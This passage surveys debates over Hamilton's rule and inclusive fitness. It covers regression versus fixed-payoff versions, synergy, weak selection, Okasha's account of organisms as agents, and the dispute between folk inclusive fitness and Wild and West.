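The rule now has the right sign at every frequency. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, attribute the deadlock to the difference between the two versions. When Nowak and colleagues wrote that the rule almost never holds, they meant the version with fixed payoffs, and they were right about that version. Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild, who called that statement "simply incorrect" in 2011, meant the regression version and were right about it too.

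The critics regard this generality as empty. To find b and c, one must already know who helps whom and how many offspring everyone has, and anyone who knows that can calculate the genetic change directly. Nowak, Alex McAvoy, Benjamin Allen and Wilson titled their 2017 paper *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions and cannot be tested empirically*. Another drawback appears in the bottom row of the table, where the "cost" is negative when 95 per cent are helpers, though nothing about hunting has changed.

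Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts that the regression version does not predict change, and compares it to a state-by-state breakdown of an American presidential election, which adds up to the national result without predicting it. Birch still values the rule as a way of sorting explanations. If a behaviour spreads even though it lowers its bearer's lifetime reproduction, either relatives are gaining enough from it or something other than selection is spreading it. A biologist who finds such a behaviour can therefore start by looking for the source of the relatedness. This makes the rule useful, but much less so than most readers of rb > c would expect.

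### Van Veelen's nested rules

The economist Matthijs van Veelen, a long-standing critic of the regression version, proposed a way to resolve the dispute in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025). He starts from the fact that one can fit many different formulas to the same fitnesses. Any formula with a constant and a term proportional to the individual's own genes yields an exactly true version of the Price equation, and with it a rule for when a trait spreads.

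The simplest rule uses only the overall association between a trait and its bearer's fitness. Adding a term for the partner's behaviour gives Hamilton's rule, and adding another for the two behaviours together gives

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

In the hunting example, b₀₁ is the ordinary benefit of 2 and r₀₁ is 1/4. The synergy of 2 is b₁₁, and r₁₁ is r + (1 − r)p, which measures how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to be in a pair where both help. These values give the full condition worked out above. As helping spreads, the payoffs stay the same and only r₁₁ changes. If the synergy is zero, the last rule reduces to Hamilton's, and if partners also have no effect, it reduces to the simplest rule.

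All three rules give the right direction of change in every population, so generality is no reason to prefer Hamilton's. Van Veelen points out that the simplest rule is just as correct, but nobody describes altruism with it because it hides the benefits that pass between relatives. By the same reasoning, biologists should not include synergy in b and c. When these coefficients change with the population's make-up, the formula probably lacks a term. Van Veelen concludes that it is pointless to ask whether Hamilton's rule holds, and that biologists should find out how fitness depends on behaviour in each case. Van Veelen told reviewers that all 12 studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests of the rule were attempts to test something that cannot fail.

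The *eLife* reviewers found the analysis sound but not entirely new, since in 1985 Queller had proposed a rule with an extra term for synergy. One saw a possible "big step towards reconciliation", because a harsh critic of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. The same reviewer doubted that the longer rules would be much use in fieldwork. Biologists seldom estimate even r, b and c, and more often test whether helping increases with relatedness. Van Veelen conceded that such comparisons may be largely unaffected.

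The family of rules is the best available answer to the question about gene frequencies. It doesn't settle the other two questions, because a rule can correctly describe how a variant spreads without giving any individual a quantity to maximize.

### Who gets the credit for joint effects

As Birch explains, Hamilton's definition counts a queen's larvae towards the inclusive fitness of the workers that rear them. This method works only if each individual's offspring can be divided into portions that each have a single cause. If two animals each gain 2 offspring by hunting together, and both would lose them if either stopped helping, then each hunter is responsible for all 4. Adding up the offspring credited to each hunter therefore counts the same 4 twice.

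Suppose we accept the double counting and credit each helper with everything that would be lost if it alone stopped. Helping is then worth −1.5 + 2 + ¼ × (2 + 2) = 1.5 with a partner that helps, and −1.5 + ¼ × 2 = −1 with one that does not. Its average value is zero if the partner helps 40 per cent of the time. But selection is neutral when a third of the population helps. At that frequency, helpers' partners help half the time and non-helpers' partners a quarter of the time, so helping has a positive value for helpers and would have a negative value for non-helpers. The measure therefore does not show that the two types are equally fit.

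The definition also requires actor's control, which fails if, for example, an animal that gives alarm calls reveals its position to predators and so benefits less from the calls of others. Birch agrees with the critics that real populations are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. Allen and Nowak concluded in 2016 that individuals have no inclusive fitness.

One could instead count the offspring each individual has. The average number for carriers of a variant then predicts its spread, with or without synergy. Levin and Grafen accept this but give two reasons why the count cannot replace inclusive fitness. First, the count depends on how an animal's partners behave, which the animal does not control, so selection cannot shape the animal to adjust it. Second, using the count requires knowing which animals carry the variant. If opportunities to help are rare, many animals that receive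 help carry the variant but have had no chance to act on it. An observer without genetic data counts them as non-helpers, which raises the non-helpers' average and makes helping look disadvantageous even while it spreads.

### The defence from weak selection

In 2011 Nowak and colleagues also complained that nobody had stated clearly what is maximized and by which process. This was unfair to Grafen, whose 2006 paper specifies both. But Grafen's proof assumes additivity, while the reply he signed with Abbot and others said additivity was unnecessary. That is true of the regression version of Hamilton's rule, which describes a population. As Birch points out, though, the concept of an individual's inclusive fitness still requires additivity.

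The usual defence is that individuals have an inclusive fitness to a good approximation when selection acts on small differences. Suppose that everyone in the hunting example helps on a fraction z of occasions, and that a rare mutant helps slightly more often, on a fraction z + δ. The mutant's advantage is

δ(−c + rb + d(1 + r)z) + rdδ²

The first term is the change in the mutant's inclusive fitness if its partner behaves like everyone else. The second comes from occasions when two related mutants both help though neither normally would have. If z is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the first term is 0.0025 and the second only 0.00005. If we ignore the second term, more helping is favoured when −1 + 2.5z is positive, which means z must exceed 0.4. The individual calculation above gave the same break-even point, so the measure that failed for all-or-nothing helpers works for small changes.

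A population that starts below 0.4 will evolve towards never helping, and one that starts above 0.4 will evolve towards always helping. In both final states, every individual maximizes its inclusive fitness given what the others do, though individuals have on average 2.5 more offspring when everyone helps.

*Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* turns the argument into a proof for two models, a game between pairs and a population of groups linked by migration. Levin and Grafen measure an actor's effects against the established behaviour rather than a life without social contact, and assume that if two behaviours are possible, so is any random mixture of them. Under these conditions, individuals maximize inclusive fitness at an equilibrium that rare mutants cannot invade, even if the payoffs are synergistic. The proof covers only organisms with one copy of each gene.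 Levin and Grafen conjecture that where mixtures are impossible, the results will not deviate in any consistent direction.

Critics find it arbitrary to defend one doubtful assumption with another. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent reasons to concentrate on small changes. Fisher had compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. A tiny random turn of the knob has an even chance of improving the focus, while a large one will probably overshoot. Later theory supports this only in part. Motoo Kimura noted that chance often eliminates mutations with small effects, and Allen Orr showed that the first steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought. Still, if complex behaviour is built up by small steps, inclusive fitness gives a constant standard of improvement. Selection might first improve what an animal does for itself, then increase its help to relatives, and later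 reduce how much reproduction it gives up to help. Each step raises the animal's inclusive fitness, even though the second lowers its own reproduction.

Birch treats maximization as a conjecture that may be true of some populations some of the time, and does not infer that organisms usually reach the maximum.

Levin and Grafen are more confident. They concede that offspring number is the better measure for exact predictions in mathematical models, but they call inclusive fitness an indispensable approximation, because without it biologists would need a new model for every species, built on genetic details that field biologists rarely have. They say its predictions may be wrong when related partners often show the same unusual behaviour on the same occasion and the payoffs are strongly synergistic. They think this is most likely in bacteria, where single genes more often control whole behaviours.

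They argue that the approximation is good enough largely because social biology has succeeded empirically. But they acknowledge that researchers use maximization as a working hypothesis and can seldom test it, because they lack the necessary genetic data. Many of the successes are findings that behaviour varies with relatedness, and van Veelen's reviewer observed that researchers cannot tell from such findings whether effects are additive or synergistic. These findings are good evidence for kin selection but much weaker evidence that organisms maximize inclusive fitness.

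## Okasha on when goals can be ascribed to organisms or to selection

Biologists who say that an organism acts as if maximizing its inclusive fitness are treating it as an agent with a goal. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when they are entitled to do this, and distinguishes two ways of talking about agents in evolution. In what he calls type 1, the agent is an evolved organism. For instance, a cactus has the goal of surviving and grows spines to keep herbivores away. In type 2, the agent is natural selection, or "Mother Nature", who picks the best variants and discards the rest. Okasha accepts type 1 on one condition, and thinks type 2 often leads to confusion.

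### Organisms and Mother Nature

An organism does not need a mind to count as an agent of type 1. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist may say that the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, although a bee is only following its hormonal impulses. The biologist could avoid mentioning wants by saying that egg-eating has the function of favouring the queen's offspring. But a function belongs to a single trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole animal, so ascribing a goal to the bee implies that its various traits work towards the same end.

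The image of Mother Nature suggests that selection itself has a goal, which, as the philosopher Walter Veit argues in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), has often misled people. Although selection shapes organisms, the examples of the helping game and the sickle-cell variant show that one can behave as if it had a goal when the other does not. In the helping game, every individual ends up making its best reply to the others, as a competent agent would, but selection does not act as if it aimed at a fitter population. With the sickle-cell variant, selection leads to the gene frequency with the highest mean fitness that random mating allows, but most people at that equilibrium lack the best phenotype. Okasha concludes that we cannot presume that selection typically produces well-adapted organisms.

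The 2022 paper connects this separation with "teleonomy", a term biologists adopted from 1958 onwards to distinguish the purposiveness of living things from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan. Okasha agrees that evolution itself has no goal but can produce organisms whose behaviour is goal-directed. But he doubts that everything biologists have called goal-directed belongs to one natural kind. A tadpole becomes a frog and a salmon finds its native stream by quite different mechanisms, and perhaps we group them only because both remind us of someone pursuing an aim. He still defends describing evolved organisms as agents, because he thinks the description captures a real pattern in most of them.

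### Unity of purpose

Okasha calls that pattern unity of purpose, and it is the condition for type 1. An organism has it if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally the organism's fitness. Okasha compares an organism without it to a person whose aims conflict so badly that nobody can say what the person is trying to do.

A gene that biases meiosis in its own favour shows how unity can fail. Normally, if a male has one copy of a variant, half of his sperm carry it. Suppose that a new variant enters 90 per cent of his sperm but reduces his number of offspring by 30 per cent. If he would otherwise have had ten offspring, he now has seven, and on average 6.3 of them carry the variant, compared with five of ten under normal meiosis. The variant therefore spreads even though it harms the male. His courtship and feeding still tend to increase his number of offspring,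 but his sperm production reduces it, so no single goal accounts for all of these traits.

Each variant on his other chromosomes therefore reaches 3.5 offspring on average instead of five, so selection favours any mutation on those chromosomes that restores fair meiosis. According to Okasha, organisms have evolved many ways of suppressing such conflict, which is why biologists can usually treat them as agents.

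The suppression is not always complete. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some X chromosomes carry genes that disrupt the development of sperm with a Y chromosome. Males with these genes produce far fewer viable sperm and father no sons. Another organism can also disrupt unity. Ants infected with a certain liver fluke climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat them. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who took the climb as a means to the ant's own survival would misunderstand it.

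The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that hardly any organism meets the condition if we read it strictly, since conflicts between genes are common. Okasha allows some disunity. Wilson replies that if unity comes in degrees, we cannot use the condition to decide when to stop treating the organism as the agent, because we could always say that the organism tolerates the parts that work against it.

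Wilson is right that the condition sets no sharp threshold, but it is still useful for single traits. We can explain why the cheating variant spreads by comparing 0.63 with 0.5, but not by saying that the male puts up with it. We don't need to appeal to one gene's advantage to explain his courtship.

### When genes and groups could be agents

Okasha thinks genes neither pursue goals nor adjust their behaviour to circumstances, so the only reason to treat them as agents is that some traits are adaptations for the benefit of a gene. In some flowering plants, for example, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed, so these genes are passed on just as well without pollen. Male sterility therefore makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant.

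Wilson finds this notion of agency thin, because a gene has unity of purpose only in that it has a single purpose, to outcompete its rivals. The biologist Andy Gardner argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) that the agent must be a particular piece of DNA, whereas Okasha follows Richard Dawkins in treating a variant, with all its copies, as the agent. Biologists also describe conflicts between the genes an animal inherits from its mother and those it inherits from its father. The same variant may come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another, so it cannot be one side in this conflict. On Gardner's view, a piece of DNA may benefit from helping copies of itself elsewhere.

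The main obstacle to ascribing goals to groups is that members can gain at one another's expense. Okasha therefore treats a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism, a colony so integrated that it functions like a single body. Gardner likewise requires that selection within the group be absent or negligible, as it is among clones. They disagree about whether a trait of a clonal group must be social to count as the group's adaptation. Okasha thinks it must, and distinguishes a fleet herd from a herd of fleet individuals. Gardner replies that the best trait for a clonal group is also the best for each member, so the prediction is the same whether the trait is described as the group's adaptation or the members'.

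Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the case to insect colonies whose workers cannot become queens. In their model each colony has one queen, and only queens reproduce, so all selection is between colonies. They prove Grafen's links, which they count as six rather than four, with the colony as the agent and its reproductive success as the maximand. The links hold whether the genes of the queen, the workers or both determine the colony's traits. But if the workers' genes play a part, the workers must be related to the queen. Otherwise a colony could succeed because of genes that its queen does not pass on, and differences between colonies might not change gene frequencies.

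The workers need not be clones of the queen, because they can pass on their genes only through her. This removes the conflict that Liao and colleagues found, in which a worker might do better by leaving to breed. But the model also leaves out the difference between the sexes, so it omits any conflict over how many sons and daughters the colony raises. Like Grafen's links, the theorem defines what would be optimal for a colony but doesn't imply that colonies achieve it.

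### Whether theory can identify the goal

In his book, Okasha also examines Wright's adaptive landscapes, Fisher's theorem and Grafen's links, and finds that none of them gives a theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. He writes that the assumption that organisms are well adapted must rest on "empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

Gardner thinks this misses how biologists work. They calculate a trait's optimum to predict how the trait will vary between individuals or species, and seldom ask whether the trait has reached it. To calculate the optimum, they must know whose goal defines it. In Gardner's view, Fisher's theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and its fitness as the goal, and a modified version for interacting relatives identifies inclusive fitness as the goal. Neither version implies that adaptation is perfect.

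Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own "agenda" into Fisher. Veit, who quotes the reply, agrees that Gardner is the one relying on a priori argument. Veit thinks biologists should find out how selection has acted on a group or organism before they call it an agent. He also complains that the book contains long analyses of concepts but little about how agents evolved.

Gardner's description of biological practice is convincing, but the theorem cannot support the use he makes of it. The equality between Fisher's partial change and the genetic variance requires fair meiosis. The cheating variant spreads even though it lowers its carriers' fitness, so the equality fails in that case. The theorem therefore assumes part of the unity that makes an organism a plausible agent. As Okasha maintains, whether real organisms have that unity is an empirical question.

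### Folk inclusive fitness

Even if an organism has unity of purpose, biologists must still decide which quantity is its goal. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (Fromhage and Jennions 2019) argues for "folk inclusive fitness" rather than inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it. Folk inclusive fitness counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it has only because others helped, and adds its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. It is called "folk" because many textbooks already define inclusive fitness this way, which theorists regard as a mistake.

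One of their arguments is about Hamilton's exclusion of offspring that depend on others' help. In a press release, *Organisms aim to maximize inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* (2019), Jennions remarked that nobody can understand a queen bee in isolation from her workers. The paper illustrates this with a species in which raising two offspring takes one breeder and one helper. Suppose an animal can choose its role and its partner must take the other. If we exclude every offspring that depends on help, a breeder scores 0 and a helper 2r, so the animal should help. The folk measure includes those offspring, so a breeder scores 2 and a helper still scores 2r. The animal should then breed, which is the right answer unless the two are clones.

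Their other argument extends the reasoning about cheating genes. They borrow the biologist Egbert Leigh's image of a "parliament of genes", in which the majority combine to suppress a gene that harms the rest. To represent the majority's interest, they imagine a reference gene that is rare, is passed on by fair meiosis and almost never affects its carrier. Such a gene leaves the most copies when its carrier's folk inclusive fitness is highest. In the meiosis example, it would reach 3.5 offspring if the cheating succeeded and five if another gene suppressed it.

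Low expression matters because relatives who share a gene may otherwise show the same behaviour at the same time. Suppose that helping a sibling lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the sibling's by 10, but that the benefit disappears if both siblings help. A gene that always makes its carriers help cannot spread, because only siblings without the gene ever benefit. If the gene only occasionally makes one sibling help, it can spread, since the sibling who benefits has a one-half chance of carrying it and half of 10 is more than 1. Fromhage and Jennions infer that a population of non-helpers would not last once such mutations arose. They have no evidence that genes which cancel their own benefit by always being expressed exist in nature, but discuss them because many models assume genes that are always expressed.

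They conclude that a population is evolutionarily stable only if its members already maximize their folk inclusive fitness. They do not claim that this is enough for stability, or that folk inclusive fitness rises over time. Like Hammerstein's argument, theirs also depends on the right mutations occurring. In *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* (2024), Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues defend the general approach. They argue that a measure of fitness should focus on what an individual causes, because selection tends to shape organisms on that basis.

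### Wild and West's reply

In November 2026 Wild and West argued in reply that inclusive fitness only seems to fail because more has been removed than the effects of partners' unusual behaviour. In the example of the breeder and the helper, an animal that becomes more inclined to help loses offspring at a rate of 2 and gains 2r through its partner, where r is their relatedness. The net effect, −2 + 2r, is negative unless the two are clones, so inclusive fitness also favours breeding.

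In a puzzle from the 2024 paper, a parent can save only one of two drowning children and had help in producing one of them. If the parent's inclusive fitness excluded the child produced with help, the parent should save the other. Wild and West again reply that the past help is part of the background to the decision, so both children count equally. Hamilton's wording, which removes "any of the harms or benefits" of the social environment, fits Fromhage and Jennions's reading better. But Wild and West can point to decades of models, for example of sex ratios, that would make no sense if biologists had ignored ordinary competition from neighbours.

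They object mainly that the folk measure double counts. Suppose a rare gene always makes its carriers help a full sibling, so that the helper loses c and the sibling gains b. Half of the carriers' siblings also have the gene, so a carrier receives b/2 on average. The table shows the change in each measure for a carrier, and the last column shows what would happen if that carrier alone did not help.

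| | Inclusive fitness | Folk measure | Folk measure without its own help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping | −c | −c | 0 |
| Help given, times 1/2 | b/2 | b/2 | 0 |
| Help received | not counted | b/2 | b/2 |
| Total | b/2 − c | b − c | b/2 |

If c is 1 and b is 1.5, the folk measure gives +0.5 and inclusive fitness gives −0.25. The difference in offspring between carriers and non-carriers is b/2 − c. Here carriers have 0.25 fewer, so the gene declines and inclusive fitness has the correct sign. The folk measure credits the same act of help to both the giver and the receiver.

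Fromhage and Jennions had anticipated this objection in 2019. They proposed comparing an animal's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that animal alone had not acted. The difference between the last two columns is (b − c) − b/2, or b/2 − c, which is the right answer. They regard this comparison as the ordinary way to separate a cause from a correlation, as in a controlled experiment. Wild and West think the method makes two errors that cancel out, since it adds the help received and then subtracts it.

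The two sides also disagree about whether double counting matters when a gene is rarely expressed. Suppose carriers help on 1 per cent of occasions. When one of them helps, its sibling has only a 0.5 per cent chance of helping too, so Fromhage and Jennions can neglect the overlap when they compare acting with not acting. But over many occasions a carrier still receives as much help as it gives after weighting by relatedness. Wild and West are therefore right that the folk measure overstates the benefit in comparisons of carriers with non-carriers, however rarely carriers help.

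Wild and West also argue that an agent can maximize only what it controls, and no animal controls the unusual help it receives. A partial answer, from Fromhage and Jennions (2019), is that an animal must still turn help into offspring, for instance by putting resources into its gonads. A simpler answer is that help an animal receives whatever it does adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change which option is best. The folk measure can therefore rank one individual's options, which is all that as-if maximization requires, even though it is a poor guide to which of two individuals carries the more successful gene.

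Fromhage and Jennions's strongest claim for their correction is that it also works with synergy, where Hamilton's method of dividing up offspring fails. In the earlier example of animals that hunt in pairs, their correction implies that helping breaks even when the partner helps 40 per cent of the time. This threshold is wrong for a gene that always makes its carriers help, but right for a rare gene that only occasionally changes their behaviour. Wild and West respond that, in practice, the folk approach relies on weak selection just as inclusive fitness does. The hunting example supports them, because inclusive fitness under weak selection gives the same break-even point.
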